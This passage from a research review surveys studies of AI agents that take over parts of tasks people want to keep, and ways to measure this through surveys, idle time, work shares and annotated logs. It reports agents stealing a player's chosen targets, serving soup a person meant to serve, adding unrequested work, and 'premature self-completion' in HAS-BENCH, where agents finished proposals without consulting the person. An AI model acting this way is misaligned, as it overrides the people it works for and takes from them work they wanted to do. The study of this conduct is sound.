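The ratings are some evidence that predictability isn't the whole explanation. Seeing fixed settings made the agent seem much more predictable to players but hardly more enjoyable, while being able to choose the settings increased enjoyment without making the agent seem more predictable. But this is evidence about which agent people liked, and they may have chosen their settings for other reasons.

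Players may also not have known that they were giving up points. They earned a bonus for each dish delivered, so they had a reason to look for the best combination of settings. But there were nine combinations (two settings with three options each), and a player had only three rounds with the controllable agent in a kitchen before the final choice.

A new experiment could separate the explanations by having the agent announce its next job. Players who discouraged deliveries only to know what the agent would do should then stop, while those who wanted to serve should continue. The researchers could also ask players beforehand which job they enjoy, and show them the average score for every combination so they know if they are giving up points.

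### Agents that took the player's target

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) built a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets worth up to 15 points each. The person clicks on a target to chase it, which can show what they are trying to do more clearly than steps across a kitchen. The target disappears when either player catches it. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five agents and chose the one they preferred. They did this once with at most five targets on the screen and once with up to 15.

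| Agent | What it did | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Planned for the most points and ignored the person's target | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left out targets the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, but stayed in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, but paused about as long as the person between targets | 50% | 54% |
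| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

People liked the Ignorant agent least, even though the team scored best with it when there were few targets. Respecting the person's choice, as the Omit agent did, lowered the team's score only slightly when there were few targets and made almost no difference when there were many.

Mayer and colleagues also counted "steals", in which the agent caught a target that the person had clicked first. When targets were scarce, people were much less likely to choose an agent that stole more. The evidence for this was weak when targets were plentiful. A steal nearly fits the definition of takeover, since the person had chosen the target and not handed it over. But the instructions were to maximise the team's score, so the click may show which target the person thought was best for the team, not one they particularly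 wanted to catch.

People tended to reject agents whose scores were very different from their own, and they minded falling behind more than getting ahead. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution. The popularity of the Bottom-Feeder agent, which left the valuable targets to the person, supports this conclusion. The agent was much less popular when there were many targets on the screen, probably because the low-value ones were no longer worth anyone's time.

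Equal scores can't be the whole explanation, however. The Delay agent paused to narrow the gap in performance, but at the lower number of targets, 77 percent of people chose the Omit agent over it. They seem to have wanted an agent that left their targets alone and still worked hard on the others.

### Who controls the robot?

A person can also keep control of a task by deciding how someone or something else will do it. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied this with household robots in *Preserving Sense of Agency*. Sense of agency is the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their consequences. The researchers described four ways of running the same robot to 21 people, who rated how much agency each would give them.

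| How the robot works | Predicted sense of agency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The person steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
| The person teaches it, and it then acts alone | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, using the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it by remote control | 1.4 |

In the study's statistical model, a robot acting alone lowered the rating by 0.87, while the involvement of a third party, either the operator or the manufacturer that wrote the program, lowered it by 2.00. The two effects overlapped, so a robot with both features lost 1.88 points rather than the combined 2.87. If the person trusted the third party, the predicted rating of the operator's robot rose to about 2.6, roughly the same as that of the robot the person had taught.

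Control over the robot's programming therefore seems to matter more than whether the robot acts alone. However, the robot that learned from its owner, unlike the manufacturer's robot, was also described as having a controller that let the owner take over if dissatisfied, which may explain part of its advantage.

People sometimes preferred a robot that gave them little sense of agency. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred one of the two robots that acted alone. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with a sick mother, most wanted to steer the robot themselves. One participant liked the robot they had taught because it would represent them better in the game. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, people overwhelmingly chose to steer, and they ranked the manufacturer's robot last.

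These answers suggest that people want to keep a task to prevent a serious mistake or to be personally present for someone. But the sample was only 21 people, all under 35 and nearly all with some college education, and none of them used the robots in the study. Yang and colleagues recommend further work with disabled people, whose preferences matter especially for assistive robots.

### How much involvement do workers want?

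Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked about many more tasks in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveying 1,500 US workers about 844 computer-based tasks from 104 occupations. Each worker rated familiar tasks from their own job. The researchers also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much an agent depends on a person for a given task. Human agency here means a person's capacity to shape outcomes through their own choices and actions.

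| Level | Role of the agent and the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best |
| H3 | The agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose H3. Editors were the only occupation in which workers most often chose H5. Workers chose a higher level than the study's AI experts thought necessary for 47.5 percent of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9 percent.

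Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers the level of agency workers desire, but the question asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". An editor who loves editing would have to answer H1 if she believed an agent could do it alone, and one who hates it might answer H5 if she didn't trust agents. The gap between workers and experts may therefore partly reflect a disagreement about what agents can do. Agents have become much more capable since the researchers collected the answers in early 2025, so people may now give lower answers without wanting to do any less themselves.

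In a separate, more direct question, workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do the whole task if it could, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether automation might threaten their job. The average answer was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks. Only 7.1 percent averaged 4 or more and 6.2 percent averaged 2 or less, so there were few tasks that workers as a group clearly wanted to hand over or keep. An average near 3 can also result from a split between people who want to keep a task and those who would gladly give it up.

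Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, and their average rating was above 3 for only 17.1 percent of their tasks. Several distinguished between parts of their work. One wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but not to create content, and another used it for research but insisted on making the designs themselves. An assistant that treated "design work" as a single task would miss this distinction.

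### Work that people gladly hand over

Among workers who at least moderately favoured automating a task, 69 percent said that doing so would free up time for more valuable work, and 47 percent called the task repetitive. Workers are especially willing to give up pointless work. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), workers rated how pointless their tasks were and how much they wanted to automate them. When a task was rated one standard deviation more pointless than average, the wish to automate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. For pointless tasks, workers preferred fast, simple and decisive agents and cared less about how the agents did the work.

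People may also be glad to give up managing a task. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which the agent leads and calls on the person when needed, much as agents usually call on software tools. Each person first filled in a questionnaire about their abilities, knowledge and preferences, and about which decisions needed their approval. The agent then divided the task into steps, tracked progress and asked the person for ideas, preferences and decisions.

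Sixteen people planned trips and another 16 wrote story outlines. Each person completed two similar tasks, one with the agent in charge and one they led themselves, using AI tools as needed. Both setups used the same language model.

| Measure | Agent led | Person led |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story quality, scored by a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Story comparisons won, judged by people | 61% | 37% |
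| Mental effort in story writing | 70.6 | 87.9 |
| Rating of collaboration, travel plans | 5.36 | 4.46 |
| Rating of collaboration, stories | 5.71 | 4.09 |

The results improved, and people found the collaboration better even though they were not in charge. This seriously challenges the idea that an assistant should always let the person lead. Participants said they spent less effort writing prompts and checking answers, and more on decisions that mattered. One said the system helped them keep the story they had in mind while improving its structure.

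However, the agent that led also followed guidelines for friendly conversation, which included encouragement, humour and emoji. This style may partly explain the higher ratings of collaboration, though it is unlikely to explain the more accurate travel plans. The researchers also set the tasks, and each run lasted only 15 minutes. Someone planning their own holiday might enjoy comparing hotels and want to do more than state a preference. Some participants felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding points where people can check the direction and take more control.

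Office workers made a similar distinction about an agent that joined their team chats, documents and bug trackers. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company. The interviewees readily gave the agent background work such as summarising discussions and managing information. But one wanted people to keep making the decisions, and another wanted people to keep some responsibilities so that they could improve and advance in their careers. An assistant can easily miss this wish to improve, because a person may want to keep a job that they do slowly and don't yet enjoy.

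People who felt they had a say in adopting the agent were more patient with its mistakes, while one person who felt the company had imposed it objected to much of what it did. Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees to include both positive and negative views, so the interviews are useful for finding reasons but not for estimating how common those reasons are.

### What predicts the wish to keep a task?

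The broadest comparison, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), covers 45 tasks in nine areas of work and private life. Each of the 289 participants, all US adults who had used AI, judged one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 answers. As in the survey of workers, the main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it.

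People wanted to hand over less when they worried that losing the task would make life less exciting or fulfilling. This held after adjusting for trust, privacy concerns, expected savings and other differences. People wanted to hand over more when they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. They were most willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate physical health, mental health and professional tasks. Privacy worries varied a lot between these areas but did not predict how much people wanted to hand over after adjusting for the other factors.

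The survey of workers also found a modest link with enjoyment. Tasks that workers enjoyed more tended to rank lower on the wish to automate (a correlation of −0.28), as did tasks that raised more concern about job loss (−0.22). Differences in enjoyment account for only about 8 percent of the variation in how the tasks rank, so an assistant that knew only how enjoyable people find a task on average would often guess wrong about whether they want to keep it.

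These data suggest that people are more likely to keep a task if they find it fulfilling, if a mistake could do serious harm, or if it involves creative work or care for someone close to them. They are more likely to hand it over if it is repetitive or pointless and they trust the agent to do it. The evidence is strongest for fulfilment and pointlessness, because the surveys measured them directly. The evidence for risk and care comes mainly from the small robot study, and the evidence for creative work comes from one group of occupations.

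People's reasons for keeping a task affect whether they will hand it over as agents improve. A parent who prepares a snack because they don't trust the robot with allergies may hand over the job once the robot has proved reliable, while one who enjoys cooking for their child may keep doing it however good the robot becomes. Researchers who ask how much of a task people would automate can't tell these two cases apart unless they also ask why.

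Conflicts over enjoyable work could become common. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers about 171 tasks and compared their answers with a patent-based estimate of how far AI could do or speed up each task. Workers linked the tasks that scored higher on this estimate to creativity, happiness and freedom, and those that scored lower to relationships and meeting people in person. The estimate doesn't measure which tasks employers have handed over to AI, but the results suggest that agents will often be able to do the work people like.

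Nearly all these surveys cover whole tasks, but an agent usually takes over only one step. Wheeler and colleagues came closer to studying steps when they asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. In 66 percent of the usable answers, people asked for help or suggestions, and in 48 percent they asked for the AI to do the work, so at least 14 percent of the answers included both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they stay involved, although only 9 percent of the answers explicitly reserved a review or a final decision for the person. The other respondents may have taken that role for granted or may not have wanted it.

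## What do work shares and idle time reveal?

Researchers can survey people about what they want to do, but a researcher studying a finished episode often has only the log. The log records who performed each step and when, which is enough to calculate each partner's idle time and share of the work, even without knowing what anyone wanted to do.

The timing measures come from research on robots that share a workspace with a person. *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) described four of them as measures of fluency, which is how smoothly teammates coordinate their actions. *MAD-TN* (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, 2019) added concurrent inactivity.

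| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Human idle time | Share of the episode in which the person performs no action |
| Robot idle time | Share of the episode in which the robot or agent performs no action |
| Concurrent activity | Share of the episode in which both are active |
| Concurrent inactivity | Share of the episode in which neither is active |
| Functional delay | Time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other partner's action that depends on it |

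Functional delay is negative when the second partner starts early, for example when a robot begins to pick up an object that the person is still putting down.

### One minute in the kitchen

Suppose a person and an agent make one soup in a 60-second episode of Overcooked. The soup needs three onions and cooks for 12 seconds.

| Seconds | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Adds an onion | Adds an onion |
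| 12–24 | Adds the third onion | Stands still |
| 24–30 | Fetches a plate and puts it by the pot | Stands still |
| 30–36 | Stands still | Stands still |
| 36–48 | Stands still | Picks up the plate and fills it |
| 48–60 | Stands still | Delivers the soup |

The person is idle for 30 seconds (50 percent of the episode) and the agent for 24 (40 percent). Both are active for 12 seconds (20 percent) and neither is active for 6 (10 percent). The functional delay for the plate is also 6 seconds, because the person puts it down at second 30 and the agent picks it up at second 36. The soup was still cooking until then, so the delay does not mean the agent was slow.

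Concurrent inactivity follows from the other shares:

concurrent inactivity = human idle time + agent idle time + concurrent activity − 100%

Here that is 50 + 40 + 20 − 100, or 10 percent. The figure is convenient to report, but it adds no information if a study already gives the other three.

The person may have put the plate by the pot to serve the soup themselves, in which case the agent took over the last two steps. Or they may have put it there for the agent, handing those steps over. The timeline and every measure are the same in both cases.

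### What counts as idle?

*Idle* can also mean different things. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) counted a pause as idle time only if the participant could have moved during it. Two members of the research team labelled the pauses from video, and their labels agreed closely on the footage they both labelled.

To apply a similar rule to the kitchen, we have to decide when the person had something useful to do. If they had nothing to do until the agent emptied the pot at second 48, their idle time falls from 50 to 20 percent. But if they could have served the soup themselves, they had something to do from second 36, and their idle time falls only to 40 percent. The answer depends partly on whether we think of serving as the person's job or the agent's.

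Automatic detection avoids this judgment but has other problems. Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues (2024), in *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used motion sensors on people's hands and wrists to classify them as idle or active while they assembled furniture with a robot. Such sensors would probably not distinguish someone planning the next step from someone with nothing to do. Robots can also be idle for good reasons. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) notes that a robot may stop because of rules against hitting the person.

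### How much of the work did each partner do?

A partner's work share is the number of counted steps they performed divided by the combined total for both partners. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the share of a Minecraft house that the assistant built, and McDonald and Gonzalez tracked people's share of deliveries.

Bishop, Burgess and colleagues (2020), in *CHAOPT*, developed a broader count for the commercial game Overcooked! 2. A player gets one "productive chef action" for each ingredient they prepare, each ingredient they put on a plate and each plate they serve. Handling dishes also counts, including washing them and putting clean ones on a table. The "chef role contribution" is the participant's share of these actions minus the partner's. A participant who performs 60 percent of the actions has a contribution of +20 points.

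The person's share of the invented episode changes a lot with the choice of count:

| What we count | Person | Agent | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions added | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Onions added, plates fetched, plates filled and soups delivered | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Seconds of activity | 30 | 36 | 45% |
| Productive chef actions | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Deliveries | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The agent gets credit for three productive chef actions when it fills one plate, because the soup is counted as three plated ingredients. The person gets credit for one action for putting the clean plate by the pot. The chef role contribution is then 37.5 − 62.5, or −25 points.

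A single work share can therefore look equal even when one partner did all the serving. Reporting each kind of step separately avoids this problem. If other evidence suggests that the person wanted to serve, a researcher can then check whether they did.

The layout of the kitchen can also affect the shares. Bishop and colleagues tested their measures in a pilot in which nine novices each played with a skilled member of the research team. They analysed eight of the novices over three levels. The skilled players performed more productive actions in the first level, but the novices performed more in the third, where the kitchen is split between two rafts and the novice usually stood on the one with most of the cooking equipment. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the contribution measure can't easily separate a player's ability from the layout.

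An agent that starts next to the serving area may likewise make most of the deliveries simply because it is closer. Swapping the players' starting positions in half of the episodes would help show how much of the difference comes from the kitchen's layout.

### Do people mind idle time?

In Hoffman's experiment, people watched a simulated person and robot take turns moving objects, then rated how fluent the team seemed. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) report in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* that viewers rated the team as more fluent when the person was idle for longer. Hoffman suggested that viewers might have seen the idle time as a chance to rest. Functional delay had the strongest link with the ratings, and shorter delays made the team seem more fluent. Robot idle time and concurrent activity had no significant link with the ratings.

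Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real person and robot. Each set of three videos varied one or two measures, and about 50 people watched each set and rated eight statements about the team. Reducing the person's idle time from 86 to 73 percent made little difference to the ratings, except that viewers agreed more strongly that the human was the most important team member.

In the clearest result, viewers agreed more that the team worked fluently together when concurrent activity rose from 28 to 49 percent and concurrent inactivity fell from 5 to 3 percent. The data were about 18 times as likely if the videos affected this rating as if they didn't. The other seven statements showed no such effect. Because both measures changed together, the experiment doesn't show which one affected the rating.

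People who do the task themselves may feel differently from people who watch a video. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 participants sorted materials with a robot. They found the work more fluent and engaging when they and the robot worked at the same time than when they took turns, and the study attributes this mainly to less human idle time. This is better evidence of how waiting feels than a video study can provide, because the participants did the waiting themselves. But working simultaneously also changes the pace of the task and how closely the person has to watch the robot, so idle time may not fully explain the difference.

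A robot can reduce a person's idle time without taking the objects they are reaching for. In *Intuitive & Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Felip, Gonzalez-Aguirre and Nachman, 2022), a person and a robot packed 16 objects into a box together. The robot predicted which object the person was reaching for, chose one away from it, and reached for that one before the person had finished. This cut human idle time by about half and average packing time from 40.7 to 36.5 seconds, compared with a robot that waited for the person to withdraw their hand from the box. The robot worked faster partly because it left the person's object alone. The researchers didn't report asking anyone how they felt about working with it.

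### Idle time with eight ways of sharing the work

A person can also spend a lot of time idle without losing any work to a robot. For *Grip-that-there* (2021), Mahadevan, Sousa and colleagues had 16 people stack blocks with a robot in virtual reality, using eight methods of deciding which blocks the robot should pick up. In four, the participant assigned blocks to the robot, for example by voice, from a menu or by pushing a block towards it. In the other four, the robot chose by rules such as taking the nearest block or avoiding the area where the participant was looking.

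Participants could place only the eight yellow blocks and the robot only the eight black ones, so participants always placed 50 percent of the blocks. Their idle time was still high with every method. With all methods except the menu, they were idle for significantly longer when they and the robot built separate stacks than when they had to alternate blocks in the same stack.

This is surprising, because alternating gives people more reasons to wait. Mahadevan and colleagues suggest that participants worked faster than the robot, finished their own stacks and then waited for it to finish. The robot couldn't place yellow blocks, so it had not taken over their work. Participants also spent some of the recorded idle time checking whether the robot had understood an assignment.

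The participants' ratings show that control matters separately from time. They felt more in control with the explicit methods in 47 of 64 paired comparisons, and with the automatic methods in 9. But they rated the automatic methods better for working in parallel with the robot in 32 comparisons, and the explicit methods better in 20. Eleven of the 16 participants ranked voice first, and 13 ranked the menu last. People seem to have wanted control that took little effort.

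### When idleness is acceptable

Sometimes there is little point in an extra person helping. Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *People evaluate idle collaborators based on their impact on task efficiency*, tested whether people take this into account when they judge someone who isn't working. They adapted a formula from computing called Amdahl's law, which estimates how much faster a job gets done when more processors share it:

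speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the job that people can share, and s is how many times faster that part goes with the extra person. Suppose dinner guests have to carry plates to the kitchen and wash them at a single sink, and each part is half the job. Only the carrying can be shared. If a second person joins the first, carrying goes twice as fast and the whole job goes 1.33 times as fast. If a sixth person joins five others, the whole job goes only 1.09 times as fast. The model predicts that idleness is more acceptable when the speedup is small and there is less work to do.

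In the first experiment, 286 people saw pictures of guests washing dishes or preparing a salad while one guest stayed seated. They rated the seated guest's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). Ratings were about 1.0 point lower for a group of two than for a group of four, and 0.6 points higher for a group of six. They were also 1.0 point higher when the group had one plate or carrot to deal with instead of four.

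A second experiment, with 271 people, varied the number of sinks or cutting boards. People found idleness less acceptable when there were six than when there was one, because the extra guest would have had somewhere to work. In the third, 284 other people estimated how much faster the job would have gone with the seated guest's help. The greater the estimated speedup, the less acceptable people in the first experiment had found idleness, with a correlation of −0.98 across the nine combinations of group size and workload.

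The fourth experiment replaced the kitchen with students typing flashcards on a limited number of computers, so crowding was no longer an issue. The 283 participants showed the same pattern. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that observers consider efficiency when they judge idleness. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because its fit did not differ significantly from that of simpler models in the first two experiments.

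These results give designers of assistants a good reason not to treat all idle time as a failure. But the participants judged whether a guest should have helped with the washing up, which few people look forward to, not whether the guest had wanted to help.

The same reasoning can give the wrong answer when applied to takeover. Suppose an agent can make a soup alone in 60 seconds, and the person's help would reduce this to 58. The speedup is only 1.03, so the person's idleness looks acceptable. But very fast agents are also the most likely to leave people with nothing to do, as in the early Overcooked trials, where players felt uncomfortable because they could contribute so little.

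### When a busy person loses the work they wanted

A person can also lose the part of a task they wanted to do without ever being idle. In another minute of Overcooked, midway through a game, two soups are ready and two other pots are empty. The person wants to cook, but the agent puts all six onions into the empty pots. The person spends the whole minute fetching two plates, filling them and delivering both soups.

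The person does none of the cooking, but this shows up only in the separate count of onions. The other measures make the collaboration look close to ideal. Human idle time is zero, concurrent activity is 100 percent, the work is evenly divided at six steps each, and the person makes every delivery.

Trying to prevent a takeover can also make someone look busier. In the block-stacking study, some participants moved their yellow blocks closer to themselves so the robot wouldn't try to pick them up. Mahadevan and colleagues recorded moves like these as overhead, separately from idle time and progress on the task. In a simpler log, they would count as activity. In the kitchen, a player who hurries to reach the pot before the agent would also be less idle, but only because they expect to lose the soup. To recognise this, an observer would have to label what the player was trying to do and when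 they gave up.

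## What do annotated episodes show that counts miss?

An annotated episode is a recorded episode in which a human or model reader has labelled who began, finished, gave up or undid each step. Labelling takes longer than counting steps because the reader has to follow what the person was trying to do. But it can show that the player in the last example lost the cooking to the agent, despite staying busy for the whole minute.

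### Five labels

A reader looking for takeover could use these labels:

| Label | What the reader looks for | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Showed an intention | The person picks up what a step needs and heads for it, or says they will do it | Nobody else seemed to be doing it |
| Assistant acted first | The assistant does the step before the person can | The assistant had already started |
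| Gave up | The person turns away or puts the object down | Something more urgent came up |
| Undid the work | The person removes or redoes what the assistant did | The assistant made a mistake |
| Handed over | The person asks the assistant to do the step, or chooses a setting or routine that leaves it to the assistant | The person thought the assistant would do it anyway |

Takeover is likely if the person was able to do the step and showed an intention to do it, but the assistant acted first without being handed the step. The evidence is stronger if the person then gives up or undoes the assistant's work. A hand-over has to come before the assistant acts, so a player who says "fine, you do it" after the assistant has taken the soup has not handed it over.

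Annotators for *CoMind* (2026), a study of people working together, had to ask whether a helper would still have acted if the leader had done nothing. Annotators studying takeover can similarly ask whether the person would have done a step if the agent had done nothing.

The reader also needs to see the whole episode, because a player who keeps losing soups to the agent may stop going for them.

### Two rounds with the same numbers

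The following invented log adds detail to the one-minute episode in the previous section, in which the person put a plate by the pot and the agent used it to serve the soup. In this version, players can send a short message by pressing a key.

| Seconds | Agent, both rounds | Person, round A | Person, round B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | Adds one onion, then stands still | Adds two onions | Adds two onions |
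| 24–30 | Stands still | Fetches a plate and puts it by the pot | Fetches a plate, puts it by the pot and sends "you serve" (**handed over**) |
| 30–36 | Stands still | Waits | Waits |
| 36–42 | Picks up the plate and starts filling it (**acted first** in round A) | Reaches for the plate (**showed an intention**), then turns away (**gave up**) | Walks to the onions |
| 42–60 | Finishes filling the plate and delivers the soup | Stands still | Stands still |

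In both rounds, the score is 20 points, the person and the agent each perform three of the six counted steps, and each is idle for 24 seconds. But the labels suggest takeover in round A and delegation in round B.

The label for round A could still be wrong. The player may have reached for the plate to pass it to the agent, then seen that there was no need.

### Do two readers agree?

One way to test the labels is to have two people annotate the same recordings independently. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading, because takeover may be rare and two readers who hardly ever use the label will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

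κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers judge 100 steps that an agent performed. They both label the same 10 steps as takeover and the same 80 as something else. Each also labels 5 steps as takeover that the other doesn't, so they agree on 90 percent of the steps.

Each reader labeled 15 percent of the steps as takeovers. If they had assigned their labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen takeover for 2.25 percent of steps (0.15 × 0.15) and something else for 72.25 percent (0.85 × 0.85), for a chance agreement of 74.5 percent. They actually agreed on 90 percent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the second reader had never used the takeover label, the two would still have agreed on 85 percent of the steps, but kappa would have been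 0.

Annotators can reach higher agreement than 0.61 when they label what people openly say or do. For *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), two annotators labelled 1,127 remarks from programming sessions and reached a kappa of 0.853.

Agreement between the two readers doesn't show that their labels are correct. Both could decide that the player in round A wanted to serve and be wrong for the same reason.

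### Asking the person afterwards

The best check on an inferred intention is to ask the person, who knows things that the recording doesn't contain. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a careful way to do this with 25 pairs of people. One person in each pair described a route marked on their map in a text chat, while the other tried to draw it on their own map.

At three points during the task, participants recorded a few seconds of speech about what they were doing and why. As soon as they finished, they reviewed their actions and chose a reason for each, such as carrying out an agreed plan or repairing a mistake. Screenshots and the nearest recording helped them remember. This produced labels for 2,987 actions.

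People may forget their reasons or invent better ones afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore compared recordings of what participants said during the task with their later explanations. The recordings scored 0.43 for similarity in meaning to the same person's explanations and 0.33 to those of other participants at the same stage. This modest difference suggests that people remembered some of their own reasoning.

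The study also shows why it is risky to have an outside reader infer people's intentions. Three people labelled visible acts in the sessions, such as acknowledging a message or asking for a correction, and agreed well (0.81 on a version of kappa for several annotators). GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels nearly as well (0.76). But when four general-purpose models predicted the reason for a person's next action, they were right only 23 to 32 percent of the time for the person describing the route and 52 to 60 percent for the person drawing it.

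Predicting an action is harder than labelling it afterwards, so these figures probably understate how well a reader of a finished episode could do. The gap between the two roles is still useful because the person drawing mostly responded to messages that the model could read, while the person describing the route had plans that they didn't always put into words. Someone who wants to serve the soup themselves may also leave that unsaid.

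A researcher could replay seconds 36 to 42 of the kitchen episode and ask the player whether they had wanted to serve. Including clips in which the agent took over nothing would help keep the question from suggesting the answer. The researcher should also ask about steps the player never moved towards, because the player may have given up on them earlier.

### The nearest published labels

No published study appears to have labelled recorded episodes for takeover by an agent, though one may have used a different term. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses "takeover" for the reverse, when a person takes control from a failing agent.

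The closest match is probably a study by Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *Kolab*, in which 50 professionals recorded their screens while working with Claude on problems from their own jobs. Two annotators traced what happened to the agent's output, including after it left the chat. One architect asked for a floor plan, then rebuilt the walls in design software and kept the parts they liked. The annotators labelled 692 such responses. People adopted the output unchanged in 65.9 percent of cases, modified it in 19.1 percent and rejected it in 15.0 percent. In legal work, they modified 41 percent.

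These labels capture how people undo or rework what an agent has done, but the labeled episodes usually begin with a request. Someone who asks for a video clip and rejects it because the sound is unusable has lost time, but hasn't lost a task they wanted to do themselves. Output that people adopt can also include work they didn't want. An architect who rated one step 4 out of 5 overall noted that the agent had added things nobody had asked for, and gave it only 2 out of 5 for contributing at the right moments without creating unnecessary work.

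### Labelling 250,000 conversations

Human annotators can't read hundreds of thousands of recordings, so researchers use models for larger collections. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model label 249,834 Claude.ai conversations on the Human Agency Scale from the survey of workers. The person led and the AI assisted in 72 percent of them, and the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2 percent.

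How much the AI did on its own varied widely by type of task. It worked mostly alone in 58.7 percent of conversations about making presentations and 53.3 percent of those about converting documents, but only 4.9 percent of those about personal medical guidance. Yet nearly every type of task included conversations at all levels of the scale. Shao, Zhao and colleagues conclude that people decide how much control to keep from one conversation to the next. If so, an assistant that always took over presentations and always held back on medical questions would often misjudge what the person wanted.

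The labels don't measure what people wanted. The instructions to the model defined the most common level as one where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". Someone who delegated a presentation and got a finished one would probably receive a low agency label, and so could someone who wanted to write the slides themselves but was given a finished set.

Some of the variation within each type of task may also be labelling error. To test each set of instructions, the researchers labelled ten conversations from another collection and compared their labels with a model's. The labels initially matched in 56 percent of cases, and the researchers revised the instructions until they matched every time. This is a weak test, because a model that is right 80 percent of the time would get all ten right about 11 percent of the time, even without revisions. The researchers couldn't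 check labels against the Claude.ai conversations because those were private. The data also exclude Claude Code and other agentic products, which have more opportunities to act without being asked.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) were more explicit in *Who's in Charge?* about what transcripts leave out. They used models to look for disempowerment, which includes people acting against their own values, in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. Because a transcript rarely reveals those values, they mostly labelled the potential for disempowerment, for example when someone repeatedly let the AI write personal messages for them. Severe potential for each kind of disempowerment they measured appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

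Occasionally a person returned and expressed regret, such as someone who had sent a message the AI drafted and then felt that it "wasn't me". Regret is good evidence that something went wrong, but many people who feel it never go back to say so. Approval doesn't reliably show that a conversation went well, because in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

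### When the score did expose the failure

Sometimes a score is enough to show that an agent should have involved the person. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, tested agents on 397 tasks, first alone and then as equal partners with a simulated person. The person had information that the agent could get only by asking, and could also comment on drafts. These are the results for 30 tasks that required a research proposal:

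| Agent | Passed alone | Passed with the person | Proposals delivered with the person | Person's share of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 66.7% | 96.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.7% | 40.0% | 96.7% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 37.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 delivered most of its proposals with very little input from the person, and none passed. Wu and colleagues call this "premature self-completion". An observer who counted only finished proposals would have thought the agent was doing well.

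The pass rate showed the failure because the agent needed information from the person to write the proposals. In the Overcooked kitchen, the agent already knows the recipe and can see the pots, so it can serve the soup without the person and lose no points. If the simulated person had put everything they knew into the first message, a capable agent could have written the proposal alone and passed. A real person who had wanted to write part of it would then have been left out, like the player with the empty plate, and the score would not have shown it.

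Claude Sonnet 4's failure to consult the person probably doesn't fully explain its result, since it also passed none of the tasks when working alone. The Llama agent involved the person most and passed none either, so more human input does not guarantee success. GPT-4.1 also simulated the person and judged the proposals, which may have favoured the agent that used the same model. All five models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents.

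### What logs can measure

Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, tried to define how much a log can reveal. In their setting, an agent proposes a chart of complex data, and an analyst accepts, rejects or changes it. They suggest five measures:

| Measure | What it asks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Does the pair do better than either partner alone? | Log |
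| Intervention efficiency | How many corrections does the analyst have to make? | Log |
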